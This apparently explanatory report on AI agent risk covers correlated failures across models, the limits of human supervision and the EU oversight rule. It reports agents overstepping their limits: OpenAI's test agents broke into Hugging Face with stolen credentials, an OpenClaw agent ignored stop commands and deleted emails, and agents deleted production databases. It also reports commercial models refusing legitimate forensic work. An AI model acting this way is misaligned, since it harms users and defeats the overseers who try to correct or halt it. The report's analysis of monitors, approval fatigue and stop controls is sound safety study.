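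The researchers tested 103 scenarios with short and long histories, and with the rule either repeated in the latest request or left in the earlier conversation. With a short history, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed the task but broke the rule in 1.0% of cases, whether or not the user repeated the rule. With a long history, the figure was still 1.0% if the user repeated the rule but rose to 12.4% if the user did not. Four other models that the researchers accessed online broke the rule in 8.9% to 9.7% of cases when the history was long and the rule was not repeated. A long history was therefore not enough to cause the problem by itself. The easiest precaution for users is to repeat an important rule when they resume a task.

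Shen and colleagues also prove a bound that holds even when the steps affect one another. If the hazard is at least ε at every step until the agent does harm, the chance of harm over n steps is at least 1 − (1 − ε)^n. With a minimum hazard of one in a thousand, the chance over 1,000 steps is at least 63.2%. To avoid this bound, a developer has to bring the hazard close to zero at some steps, for example by removing the permission that the harmful action needs.

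### The speed of the Hugging Face intrusion

The attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents in July 2026 is a useful test of how much speed matters, because investigators counted the actions. The company's reconstruction, quoted in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026), covers about 17,600 recovered actions between 02:28 UTC on 9 July and 14:14 on 13 July. The agents averaged under three actions a minute over those 108 hours, while Knight's software made the same total number of trades in about 12 seconds.

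*Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026), an analysis by the IT company noze, reports 7,677 actions on 11 July, the busiest day. That averages only about five a minute, although there may have been short bursts. Investigators may also have missed some actions, so the true rate could be higher. Fortune (2026) reported that most of the recovered actions failed, so the rate of harmful actions was lower. A Hugging Face employee also told the magazine that every destructive command the agents sent to its cloud service was marked as a trial run, which simulates a command without carrying it out.

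Five or six people, each taking one action every two minutes, could have matched the agents' average pace, though they would have had to work in shifts to sustain it for 108 hours. Hugging Face therefore had time to respond. According to noze, the agents had full control of one server by 19:53 on 11 July. They connected it to the company's private network at 21:23, and at 22:43 a stolen credential gave them administrator access to several internal clusters of servers. Cutting off the first server within an hour or two could have limited the damage considerably.

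Several of Hugging Face's security tools raised alerts, but according to noze, the company didn't connect them or raise their priority in time. Like Knight's emails, the alerts did not lead anyone to act. The credential's reach mattered more than the number of actions, because an old configuration error let it control several clusters.

Speed arguably mattered more than the average rate suggests. Agents that work day and night can try thousands of routes, and only a few have to succeed. Hugging Face's report concluded that "machine-speed offense makes ordinary weaknesses more expensive for defenders". The volume of activity can also slow the response, since a person who spent one minute reading each of the 17,600 actions would need about 293 hours.

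Hugging Face used AI to analyse the logs and says that this took hours instead of the usual days. The commercial models it tried first refused to process the attack commands because their safeguards couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The company switched to GLM-5.2, which it could run on its own machines, and now advises others to have such a model ready before an incident.

OpenAI, which was running the agents, was exposed for much longer. The agents took over the internal service Artifactory on 26 June, and OpenAI began to contain them on 20 July, 24 days later. The first alert came on 27 June, but staff let the test continue. After an outage and a restart, the agents began using a new route to the internet on 8 July, and OpenAI didn't notice suspicious activity until 19 July. Faster detection could have shortened this exposure by up to 11 days. A rule to stop the test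 at the first alert might have ended it before the agents reached Hugging Face.

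## When many copies fail together

Knight Capital lost money quickly because one faulty server sent out orders faster than staff could work out what was wrong. A slow error can be just as costly if many operators make it at once. Suppose a payroll program runs only once a month and its latest version has the wrong tax rate. On payday, every company that uses it underpays its staff.

*Correlated failure* happens when many operators fail at once because of a shared cause, such as the same code or the same model. A faster operator does more harm before someone stops it, and the more correlated the failures are, the more operators do the same harm.

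Security engineers call heavy reliance on one product a *software monoculture*, after the practice of planting a single crop, which one disease can destroy. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) credits Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) with formalising a related idea, *algorithmic monoculture*, in which many decision-makers use the same scoring rule. The rule may look like the best choice to each of them, but their shared failures can leave society worse off than if they had all used less accurate, independent judgement.

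People who do the same job tend to make different mistakes, because they have different knowledge and habits and get tired at different times. They are more likely to make the same mistake when they share a source of error, such as a misleading manual. Copies of a program produce identical errors whenever they are in the same state and receive the same input.

Agents that run on the same model fall between people and automated software. They share the model's tendencies, but each reads a different context, and chance affects what the model writes. In Anthropic's simulation of the Mythos 5 case, for example, the model did severe harm in most runs but not all.

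### Five reviewers

Suppose that five reviewers check every change to a program, and each misses 10% of the faults. The share of faults that all five miss depends on how often their errors coincide:

- **Independent reviewers.** All five miss 0.1^5 = 0.00001 of the faults, or one in 100,000.
- **Identical reviewers.** All five miss the same one in ten, so four of them add nothing.
- **Reviewers who act as one a fifth of the time.** All five miss 0.2 × 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.1^5 ≈ 0.02 of the faults, or about 2%.

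Reviewers who are independent four-fifths of the time therefore miss about 2,000 times as many faults as reviewers who are always independent. Hiring five more would barely help, because nearly all of the 2% of faults that get through are missed when all the reviewers behave like a single reviewer.

Nagaraj and Lee prove a similar result for fleets of agents built on one model. Some of the risk comes from the model, and adding agents never reduces that part below a certain level.

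### The CrowdStrike update

CrowdStrike's Falcon is security software that runs deep inside Windows to detect attacks. On 19 July 2024, a faulty update to Falcon crashed computers around the world. Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimated that the update affected 8.5 million devices, under 1% of all Windows machines. Many of the affected devices belonged to organisations that run critical services.

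CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) explains how the fault got through:

1. In February 2024, CrowdStrike added a new type of detection rule to Falcon. The definition of the rule listed 21 inputs, but Falcon's code supplied only 20.
2. The tests and the earliest rules accepted any value for the 21st input, so Falcon never had to look at it.
3. On 19 July, CrowdStrike sent out a file with a rule that required a particular value there. A program that checked such files approved it, because that program also assumed there would be 21 inputs.
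4. Falcon tried to read the missing value, went past the end of the list in memory and crashed Windows.

The checking program missed the error because it relied on the same false assumption as the rule.

CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes, according to its *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024). Machines that did not connect during that time were unaffected, but withdrawing the file did not fix those that had already crashed. TechRadar's *Microsoft believes 8.5 million devices were affected by CrowdStrike update outage* reported that staff had to apply the workaround to each computer by hand unless they could automate it. Ten days later, about 99% of the Windows machines running Falcon were back online.

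CrowdStrike already released new versions of Falcon itself in stages, first to its own staff, then to early adopters and finally to all customers, who could choose to stay one or two versions behind. It did not release the detection files in stages, which it had designed for responding quickly to new attacks.

The company paused the release of these files until 7 August, as the Center for Internet Security's *Guidance for CrowdStrike Windows Outage* (2024) noted. CrowdStrike now sends each new file to a small group of machines, watches for problems, and then either sends it to a larger group or reverses the change. Customers can also choose when and where to install the files. VentureBeat later reported that Falcon could detect repeated crashes on a machine and switch to a safe mode.

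Staged release limits how many machines can fail before anyone notices. If CrowdStrike had sent the faulty file to 1% of the affected machines first and stopped there, about 85,000 would have crashed instead of 8.5 million. But staged release also makes most customers wait longer for protection against a new attack.

Staged release works best for obvious failures. A crash shows up within minutes, but a flaw that exposes records, or appears only with unusual input, may pass through every stage unnoticed. A model update that makes agents stop working would therefore be easier to catch than one that makes them slightly more likely to delete the wrong file.

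Other companies took longer to change their practices. Cloudflare (2025), whose network carries traffic for many websites, described two large failures in three weeks. On 18 November 2025, its network had serious trouble for about two hours and ten minutes. On 5 December, it failed to serve 28% of the applications behind it for about 25 minutes. It named its response "Code Orange: Fail Small". In 2026, Cloudflare announced that it had finished the work that would have prevented both outages, including safer configuration changes and ways to reduce the impact of a failure.

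### The Slammer worm

Attackers can take advantage of identical software too. On 25 January 2003, a worm (a program that copies itself from one machine to another) called Slammer spread through a flaw in Microsoft's SQL Server database software. Slammer was 376 bytes long and fitted into a single network packet. When a vulnerable machine received the packet, it ran the worm and began sending copies to random addresses.

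The number of machines infected by the Slammer worm at first doubled about every 8.5 seconds. Within ten minutes, the worm had reached most of the vulnerable machines on the internet, and it infected at least 75,000 in total. Its traffic overloaded networks and disrupted cash machines and airline flights, though it didn't delete or steal data.

The Slammer worm depended on both its speed and the many machines running the same software. Its packet did nothing to a machine that ran a different company's database. The attacker needed only one flaw and one short program to threaten everyone who used an unpatched copy of the software.

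Nagaraj and Lee apply this reasoning to AI agents. If the value of an attack grows with the number of agents running on a model, but its development cost doesn't, a larger fleet is a more attractive target. Their argument depends on the attack working against most of the fleet. That was true of Slammer, but an injected instruction may work on one agent and fail on another with different text in its context.

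### Different models, same mistakes

Using models from several developers helps a company avoid a monoculture only if the models make different mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) tested whether they do, using multiple-choice answers from two public leaderboards, one covering 349 models and the other 71.

When two models were both wrong on a question from the smaller leaderboard, they picked the same wrong option 60% of the time. Choosing at random among the three wrong options, they would have matched a third of the time. On the larger leaderboard, they matched 42% of the time, compared with about 13% by chance. Models from the same company agreed on more errors. More accurate models also agreed on more errors, even when they came from different companies and had different designs.

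These figures describe which wrong answer two models choose when both are wrong. They don't measure how often both are wrong about the same question, which matters more if one model is supposed to catch the other's mistakes.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how often nine models from seven families were wrong together. The models judged 1,000 pairs of sentences, deciding whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. An answer counted as correct if it matched the one most of 100 people had given. All nine models were wrong on 51 pairs, when fewer than one would be expected if their errors were independent.

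Kohli converted this overlap into a number of independent votes. With k judges and an average correlation of φ between their errors, the panel is worth

k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

votes. The average correlation was 0.391, so the nine judges were worth 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) ≈ 2.2 votes. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be worth only 1 / 0.391 ≈ 2.6. When all nine agreed, they were still wrong about 9% of the time.

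Kohli estimated that human panels were worth between 4.0 and 5.8 independent votes, based on ten people's answers for each item. This fits the idea that people share fewer mistakes than models do. However, the correct answers also came from people, which gives the human panels an advantage, and Kohli deliberately included many pairs on which people disagreed.

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found even higher correlations, from 0.74 to 0.82, between the errors that GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini made when forecasting 568 events. The possible reasons it gives are overlapping training data, similar training from human feedback and similar designs. But some of the correlation is unavoidable, because a surprising event makes all well-informed forecasters wrong in the same direction.

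### Forty-eight versions of one program

People who work separately can still write programs that fail together. In 1986, Knight and Leveson had 27 programmers independently write a program that decides whether to launch a missile interceptor. The versions failed on the same inputs significantly more often than they would have if their faults were independent.

Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, using five agent products, 23 models and three programming languages. Of the 69 resulting programs, 48 passed an entry test, and the researchers ran each of these on a million random inputs. Two or more programs failed together on 429 inputs, whereas about 115 such inputs would be expected if the programs failed independently.

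Many of the programs contained the same geometrical mistake, across different agents and languages. They needed the smallest circle that encloses three points, but they calculated the circle that passes through all three, which can be larger.

Combining programs still helped. When three of them voted on each answer, the average number of failures fell from 387 to 131. The worst single program failed 10,469 times, and the worst trio failed 419 times. Voting could not prevent every failure because two programs can outvote a third that makes an unusual mistake, but if two give the same wrong answer, that answer wins.

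*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) found, in contrast to Kim and colleagues, that stronger models' coding failures were less like those of other models, although failures across repeated attempts by the same model were still strongly correlated. Both results may be right, since answering multiple-choice questions is quite different from writing code.

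The number of developers is therefore a poor measure of diversity. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) recommends comparing how the models behave and checking whether the differences predict the failures that matter. These checks are especially important because none of these experiments used the strongest models of late 2026.

### When one model checks another

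Companies often have a second model check an agent's work, because it is much cheaper than a human reviewer. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for the errors that two checkers both miss. If each misses a share p of the faults and the correlation between their misses is ρ, the share that both miss is

p² + ρp(1 − p)

The first term is the overlap that would occur by chance, and the second is the extra overlap from shared weaknesses.

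The miss rates in the table are invented. The correlations are averages that Gorbett and colleagues found using one method of reading a model's judgement from its internal activity, 0.26 for models from different families and 0.36 for models from the same family.

| Pair of checkers | Each one misses | Correlation | Both miss |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Independent | 10% | 0 | 1.0% |
| Different families | 10% | 0.26 | 3.3% |
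| Same family | 10% | 0.36 | 4.2% |
| Same family, more accurate | 5% | 0.36 | 2.0% |
| Identical | 10% | 1 | 10% |

A second checker helps in every case except the last, but choosing one from a different family prevents fewer misses here than halving both checkers' error rates. In the experiments, which covered 15 models, the choice of family also made little difference. Two models from different families both accepted the same false claim 8.9% of the time, compared with 9.8% for two from the same family. With another method of reading the models, pairs from different families did slightly worse, at 8.9% against 8.4%.

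The overlap may be larger in practice. Gorbett and colleagues had both models judge fixed claims, but note that errors may be more correlated when one model judges text the other wrote. Kim and colleagues found that models used as judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially ones from the same company. A judge marks a wrong answer as correct if it would have given the same answer.

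*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes the risk of using the same model to write software, defend it and test it. A model that overlooks a type of flaw when writing the code is likely to overlook it again when testing. Two copies of a model may have separate accounts and satisfy a formal rule on separation of duties, but they aren't independent.

Gorbett and colleagues also propose a way to detect some shared errors without knowing the right answers. Each model separately judges two opposite statements, for example that 61 is less than 72 and that 61 is greater than 72. If both models accept both statements, they must have made the same error. After correcting for the models' tendency to say yes, the researchers found that such contradictions exposed 30% to 78% of the shared errors in the models' written answers. The method can't detect an error if both models consistently accept the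 false statement and reject the true one.

A check is more likely to be independent if it works differently from the model. Running code on known inputs, for example, can reveal a fault that every model missed when reading the code. A human reviewer who has time to look may also notice different things.

### How errors spread between agents

In the cases so far, operators failed together because they started with the same weakness. Agents can also pass errors to each other, as people do when they repeat a rumour or copy a faulty spreadsheet.

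Shared memory is one way that many agents can fail together. If an agent wrongly records in a team's notes that a live database is disposable, every agent that later reads the notes may act on the mistake, whichever model it uses. *SoK* (Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar hypothetical case at an electricity company. An attacker corrupts a source of information, an AI assistant recommends an unsafe action based on it, and other tools keep using the same false information, which delays the recovery.

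Failures can also spread through messages, which OpenAI's agents used to share methods of attack during the Hugging Face incident. How widely an error spreads depends on how many other agents each mistaken agent misleads on average. If the average is 0.5, one error eventually affects about 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + … = 2 agents. If it is 0.9, the total is about ten. If it is above one, the error can keep spreading until few agents are left to mislead.

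Nagaraj and Lee find a similar threshold in their model and show that dividing agents into separate groups can keep a fleet from crossing it. But separation doesn't remove a weakness that all the agents share. Ten isolated agents running on the same AI model can still make the same mistake, just as computers in unconnected companies crashed when they received the CrowdStrike file.

Agents are also harder to separate when they belong to different companies. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, warn that failures can arise from interactions that no single organisation can control. A supplier can restrict what its own agent writes to a customer's agent, but it can't decide what the customer's agent does with the message.

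Many copies can also fail together in a third way, through generated code. More than 170 applications went live with the same reversed access check because their owners had all relied on Lovable to write a part of the program that few of them were likely to inspect. The applications did not need to communicate with each other to share the flaw.

Improving Lovable's agent could prevent the flaw in new applications, but someone still had to find and repair the flawed applications already running.

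### The case for uniformity

Uniform systems are easier to repair, as Microsoft's single fix for EchoLeak showed. A company that runs one database product needs only one patch to fix a flaw in it. If it ran ten, it would have to follow ten sets of security notices and employ people who understood every product. Likewise, when a developer corrects a hosted model, the correction reaches everyone who uses it.

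Diversity also gives attackers more flaws to look for. Suppose each of ten products has a 5% chance of containing a serious flaw this year, independently of the others. A company that runs all ten on equal numbers of machines has a 1 − 0.95^10 ≈ 40% chance of at least one flaw, although each flaw affects only a tenth of its machines. A company that runs a single product has a 5% chance of a flaw, but the flaw affects every machine. On average, 5% of the machines at either company are vulnerable.

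The safer arrangement depends on what the company needs to protect. A hospital that must keep some computers working has good reason not to run them all on one product. Using several products may make things worse for a company whose machines all hold the same confidential file, because an attacker has to break into only one of them.

The advantage of a single repair also depends on the repair reaching every copy. The Slammer worm used a flaw that Microsoft had released a patch for about six months earlier, but many machines still didn't have the patch. Similarly, companies that download a model and run it themselves keep the old version until they replace it.

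Even a correction that reaches everyone may contain a new error. CrowdStrike's file was a security update, and customers received it quickly because the distribution system worked as intended. A change to a widely used model carries the same risk, so a developer has reason to try it on a small share of users first, unless the flaw it fixes is doing more harm than a bad update might.

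## People supervising faster operators

A person who checks an agent's work doesn't share its model's weaknesses, which is one reason why companies still put people in charge of agents. But a supervisor can prevent harm only if five conditions hold:

- **Noticing.** The supervisor sees that something may be wrong.
- **Understanding.** They can tell what the operator is doing and what it will affect.
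- **Time.** They can act before the damage is complete.
- **A working stop.** They have a control that really halts the operator.
- **Willingness.** They will use that control, even if it interrupts useful work.

| Condition | Colleague | Conventional program | AI agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noticing | Colleagues often mention an unusual step, but nobody watches them constantly | Alarms cover only the problems that developers foresaw | The commands may be visible, but there are many and most are harmless |
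| Understanding | The supervisor can ask, and often knows the work | Someone can read the code beforehand | The agent's explanation may be wrong, and its work may exceed the supervisor's skill |
| Time | Often minutes or hours | Often less than a second | Often seconds between actions |
| A working stop | Speaking to them or suspending their account | Switching the program off or disconnecting it | Ending the process or removing its access, since a typed request may fail |
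| Willingness | Rank and politeness can get in the way | Stopping may interrupt genuine business | A long run of good results makes a warning easy to dismiss |

When stopping depends on a person, exposure continues until all five conditions hold. The engineer at GitLab met every condition except time. Knight Capital's staff noticed the problem but didn't understand it, and the OpenAI staff who investigated the alert on 27 June saw no need to stop the test.

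Even a simple stop control may go unused. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) describes an accident in February 2026 at a station in Massachusetts, where a man fell, became caught in an escalator and died ten days later. Passengers walked past him for more than 20 minutes. Two briefly pulled at him, but nobody pressed the marked stop button until an employee arrived.

Perez also had two language models classify 1,213 incidents of harm from AI, and found that the system was not stopped in about 80% of them. The missing element was mostly technical where someone could have stopped an agent but didn't, and mostly legal or institutional for economic and informational harms. The 80% may exaggerate how often supervision fails, because collections of incidents are less likely to include systems that someone stopped in time.

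### Ironies of automation

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the basic difficulty of supervising automation in "Ironies of Automation" (1983). *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) summarises her argument that the more an automated system does, the more its human operator loses skill and awareness of what is going on. The operator still has to take over when something unusual happens, which is when they need that skill most.

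Supervising a reliable system is also dull, and people's attention declines when they watch for a rare event. This decline is called *vigilance loss*. *Automation bias* is the tendency to rely too much on a system's output and discount evidence against it. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, this bias leads people to overlook problems that a system doesn't flag and to follow its advice when the advice is wrong.

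The report cites a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with suggestions from an AI system. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion if correcting it took extra effort. Supervisors may therefore let errors through because correcting them is extra work, as well as because they fail to notice them.

### Approval fatigue

Many agents ask for permission before they run a command. *Approval fatigue* is the tendency to stop paying attention to these requests after approving many of them. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission requests. This doesn't prove that users are careless, because a perfectly careful user would also approve 97% of the requests if that share were harmless.

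A better test is whether people refuse a request they should refuse. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, the text of one request changed to a clearly dangerous command, and 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

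The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than real users. This may explain some of the low refusal rate, but it doesn't explain why the rate fell during a session, since the stakes stayed the same. Some of the fall could have occurred because people who clicked quickly were more likely to reach 50 requests. Anthropic was also arguing for replacing these requests with an automated check, so it had an interest in the result.

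Independent research supports this. The software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) said they became less careful over time, clicking through familiar requests and skipping reviews when rushed. A long series of approvals may therefore reflect tiredness or a deadline more than growing trust.

The requests are often hard to judge. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and files and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases, users had switched to a mode that approves everything. In 31, the request didn't give them enough information. For example, a request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it lets the agent run whatever code the file contains.

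People seem to pay more attention to larger decisions. Anthropic's users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. Reviewing a plan also takes less time than reviewing every step. But users may reject a plan because they prefer another design, so the 39% doesn't measure how often they notice a danger. The agent may also depart from the plan after the user approves it.

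### Confidence in faulty code

With permission requests, supervisors at least know when to look. Finished work that appears correct is harder to supervise. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) asked 36 people to complete six short Python tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, failed a visible check in two, and passed the visible checks but contained a silent defect in the other two. The researchers had warned participants that the visible checks covered only basic functions.

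Participants fixed the defect in 28 of the 71 silent-defect tasks with a recorded outcome. They rated their confidence in the solution at 4 or 5 out of 5 after 34 of the 43 failures. They were nearly as confident when they had missed a defect as when they had fixed one.

Most of them had tried to check the code. The researchers traced where each attempt broke down:

| Stage reached | Tasks out of 71 |
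|---|---:|
| Did some checking beyond the compulsory test | 65 |
| Checked something relevant to the task's requirements | 40 |
| Produced evidence that revealed the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect | 30 |
| Fixed it by this route | 26 |

Two more defects were fixed by participants who inspected and edited the code without such a targeted check.

In one task, the code was supposed to add up a customer's charges and subtract refunds, but it ignored the refunds. Running the supplied example again might not reveal this. A participant who entered a charge and an equal refund would see the fault, because the balance should be zero. Participants had to think about what might go wrong to choose that test, and asking the agent to "check the code" did not replace that thinking.

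Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on the silent-defect tasks they solved and 5.8 minutes on those they didn't. Advanced programmers fixed 57% of the defects, compared with 17% for beginners. Frequent use of AI agents made no measurable difference.

Visible failures seemed to make people more careful, but only briefly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a visible failure, but only one of 11 when a correct task came in between. The second group had only six people, so the size of the drop is very uncertain. Success ranged from 8% on one task to 75% on another, so a different set of defects could have produced a quite different overall rate. The study had no comparison with code written by a colleague, so it can't show that people check agents less carefully than they check each other.

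Showing people more of an agent's work only partly helps them supervise it. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three user studies in which participants missed small but important errors in a detailed display of an agent's steps. Displays focused on the steps gave useful context but could also give people a reason to trust a wrong result.

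### The price of human review

Limiting how much an agent does between checks can keep supervision manageable. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) surveyed people working on 86 agent systems in production or pilot use, and interviewed 20 development teams. It found that 68% of the systems ran at most ten steps before a person intervened, and 74% relied mainly on people to evaluate results. Organisations often limited agents' abilities to keep them under control.

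Pan and colleagues collected the data between April and November 2025, largely through their own professional networks and events, and don't present the percentages as estimates for all agents. Practice has also changed since then. In August 2026, Anthropic made "auto mode" the default for Claude Code on several of its plans, so a classifier now checks each action instead of users approving them one by one.

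People can also review only the work most likely to be wrong. Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *READY or Not*, calculated how much review this requires. Their agents answered questions about patients' records, such as whether someone developed a kidney injury after a scan, and stated how confident they were. The system accepted the confident answers and sent the rest to a clinician, whom the researchers assumed to be right 90% of the time. They used half of the 750 cases to set the confidence threshold and the other half to test it.

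If a person reviews a share r of the cases, and the agent is right on a share a of those it handles alone, the combined reliability is

(1 − r) × a + r × 0.9

Without review, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5 had almost the same accuracy, at 72.8% and 72.5%. To meet a reliability target of 76%, a person had to review 39.2% of GPT-5.4's cases but only 29.6% of Sonnet 5's. Sonnet 5 was better at identifying its own weak answers, and it was right on about 84% of the cases it didn't send for review, compared with 78% for GPT-5.4. An organisation that compares agents only by accuracy could therefore pay for about a third more review than it needs.

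All 16 systems needed a person to review more than 90% of cases once the accuracy target reached 85%. This was partly because Chatrath and colleagues set each threshold with a margin of five percentage points, so a target of 85% meant aiming for 90%, the reviewers' own accuracy. In the test with the 76% target, Sonnet 5 and its reviewers were already right on an estimated 86% of cases.

The assumption about reviewers matters more. To meet the 76% target, reviewers would have to be right at least about 80% of the time in the arrangement with GPT-5.4 and about 68% of the time in the one with Sonnet 5. Clinicians may well be that accurate when they examine a case carefully, but no one in this study reviewed any cases. Tired reviewers who accept whatever the agent suggests would add much less than the formula predicts.

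### The OpenClaw inbox

In February 2026, Summer Yue, the director of alignment at Meta's AI laboratory, lost control of OpenClaw, an AI agent she was running on a Mac mini to sort her email. According to TechBriefly's *OpenClaw AI agent ignores instructions wipes 200 emails for Meta director* (2026), she asked it to suggest emails to archive or delete, and added "don't action until I tell you to". The agent had worked well for weeks on a small test inbox, but on her main inbox it deleted more than 200 emails.

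Yue repeatedly sent stop commands from her phone, but the agent carried on. She then ran to the Mac mini "like I was defusing a bomb" and stopped the agent there. 404 Media's *Meta Director of AI Safety Allows AI Agent to Accidentally Delete Her* reported that she later called the episode a "rookie mistake".

Yue said the large inbox had filled the agent's context. When that happens, OpenClaw compresses earlier text to make room, a process called compaction. According to AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542*, Yue said the instruction to wait for approval was lost in this process. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* reports that she had also deleted the instructions she could find that told the agent to be proactive, but thought she might have missed one. Compaction is therefore a plausible but not certain cause.

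Yue met most of the conditions for effective supervision. She noticed the problem, understood it and was very willing to stop the agent, but she had no working way to do so from her phone. Her commands were messages to the agent, as was the original instruction it was no longer following. The model may have read her commands and continued anyway, or the software may not have passed them on while the agent was busy. A stop control has to work in both situations, so it can't depend on the agent reading and obeying a message.

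Ending the program on the computer that runs it doesn't depend on how the model responds. Revoking the agent's access through the email provider would probably have worked too, and Yue might have been able to do that from her phone. Read-only access would have enforced her original instruction from the start, since the agent only had to make suggestions.

Stopping an agent from outside the conversation may still not end everything it has started because, as Perez points out, activity stopped in one place can continue elsewhere. For example, Hugging Face locked OpenAI's agents out of its systems nearly a week before OpenAI began to stop its tests.

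### Do agents push people out of the loop?

Mitchell and colleagues argue that supervising an agent wears down the abilities that supervision needs. Their argument has five main premises:

1. People have to supervise agents while they run, because developers can't test every sequence of actions in advance and a review of the final output misses some errors.
2. Good supervision takes attention, knowledge of the work and an up-to-date picture of what the agent is doing.
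3. Agents produce more material than a person can follow, and repeated requests for approval make people less attentive.
4. People who hand over their work lose practice, and beginners may never acquire the skill to judge it.
5. If developers treat approvals as evidence of good work, careless approvals may train agents to produce work that is easy to approve.

Some researchers conclude that as agents become more capable, the people supervising them become less able to intervene, and that current products make this worse.

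The third premise has the best support, from both the practitioners' accounts and Anthropic's experiment. The fourth is plausible but harder to establish for agents, because skills decline over months or years and the experiments last hours. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) notes that nearly all the research it uses on human oversight predates agents that work for long periods. Mitchell and colleagues present the feedback loop in the fifth premise as a risk and don't claim to have observed it.

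People might adapt to supervising agents, as they learned to judge search results. Dissanayake and colleagues' participants fixed 28% of the silent defects in the first round and 51% in the second, after seeing their earlier results. Some said they had started to suspect a trap, so the improvement might not last in ordinary work. Mitchell and colleagues object to the comparison with search because a search engine returns pages for a person to evaluate, while an agent asks the person to authorise actions in a plan already under way.

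Other replies accept that people can't supervise everything and try to use their attention better.

**Supervisors could review only irreversible actions.** *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes a system that blocks forbidden actions, allows low-risk ones and sends the rest to a person. It sorts actions by how much damage they could do and whether anyone could undo them. If 0.8% of an agent's tool calls are irreversible, as Anthropic's earlier usage data suggest, a thousand calls would produce about eight requests for review.

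Sorting the actions correctly is difficult. At PocketOS, the rule's author would have had to know that Railway delayed deletions made through its dashboard but not those made through the interface the agent used. If the system wrongly labels such an action as safe, the supervisor never sees it. Reducing the number of requests may not be enough, since Anthropic's testers refused only about 17% of dangerous commands even early in a session. People might do better if requests were rare and explained the action's consequences, but the experiment didn't test that.

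**Software can filter commands first.** Anthropic's classifier blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands in the same experiment, or 89%. A *sandbox*, which confines an agent to an isolated environment, can also remove the need for many approval requests. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) cites an Anthropic figure of 84% fewer requests, but adds that this works only if someone has set up the sandbox correctly.

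These results favour software as the first check, but they also raise doubts about using a person as the second. The testers caught six of the 116 commands that the classifier missed, so using both checks would have stopped 943 commands instead of 937. However, the testers had not worked behind a filter, and they might have been more alert if they had seen fewer requests. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves, which relies on them taking more care when they know the stakes.

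*When Should a Human Take Back Control?* (Yan, Roze and colleagues, 2026) proposes that a person should take over when an agent's recent errors suggest that more are coming. In the paper's model, each error raises the expected rate of further errors, and this effect fades over time. For example, an agent that misreads a file may base its next decisions on the misreading.

They tested the idea on 78 recorded coding sessions that they had not used to fit the model and that contained 52 errors. Including the history of errors improved the model's predictions on these sessions and on a second set of agent tasks. In simulations, a policy that switched between human and agent control did better overall than leaving either in charge throughout.

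This could correct the lapse that Dissanayake and colleagues may have observed, in which people relaxed after a single successful task. But Yan and colleagues assume that the supervisor learns about errors promptly. When a defect is silent, nothing prompts the supervisor to take over, and the agent's record looks best when nobody has noticed its mistakes. Each handover also takes time, because the person has to work out what the agent has been doing.

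Mitchell and colleagues accept that better tools would help, but they also want organisations to change how people work. For instance, reviewers might write down their own view before seeing the agent's recommendation, and should regularly do the work themselves, without AI. They also suggest planting known errors to test whether reviewers are paying attention, much as Anthropic did with its dangerous commands. An employer that did this would learn how good its supervision was before an accident, but it would also be monitoring its staff and could misuse the results to judge their performance.

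### The EU's human-oversight rule

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of AI systems it classes as high-risk. As Mitchell and colleagues summarise it, overseers must be able to watch for anomalies, interpret the system's output and remain aware of automation bias. They must also be able to disregard or reverse that output, and to intervene. Perez quotes the requirement that they can interrupt the system "through a 'stop' button or a similar procedure" that halts it in a safe state.

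These abilities cover much of what a supervisor needs, including a way to stop the system, but the article doesn't yet apply. According to *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026), the EU has postponed the obligations for high-risk systems until 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the type of system.

Many agents will remain outside the rule even then. A system is high-risk if it is a regulated product or a safety component of one, or if its intended use falls into one of eight listed areas, such as education or the administration of justice. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) classifies an agent that ranks job applicants as high-risk, but not ordinary coding agents. Article 14 would therefore probably not have covered the agents that deleted the databases of PocketOS and Replit's customer.

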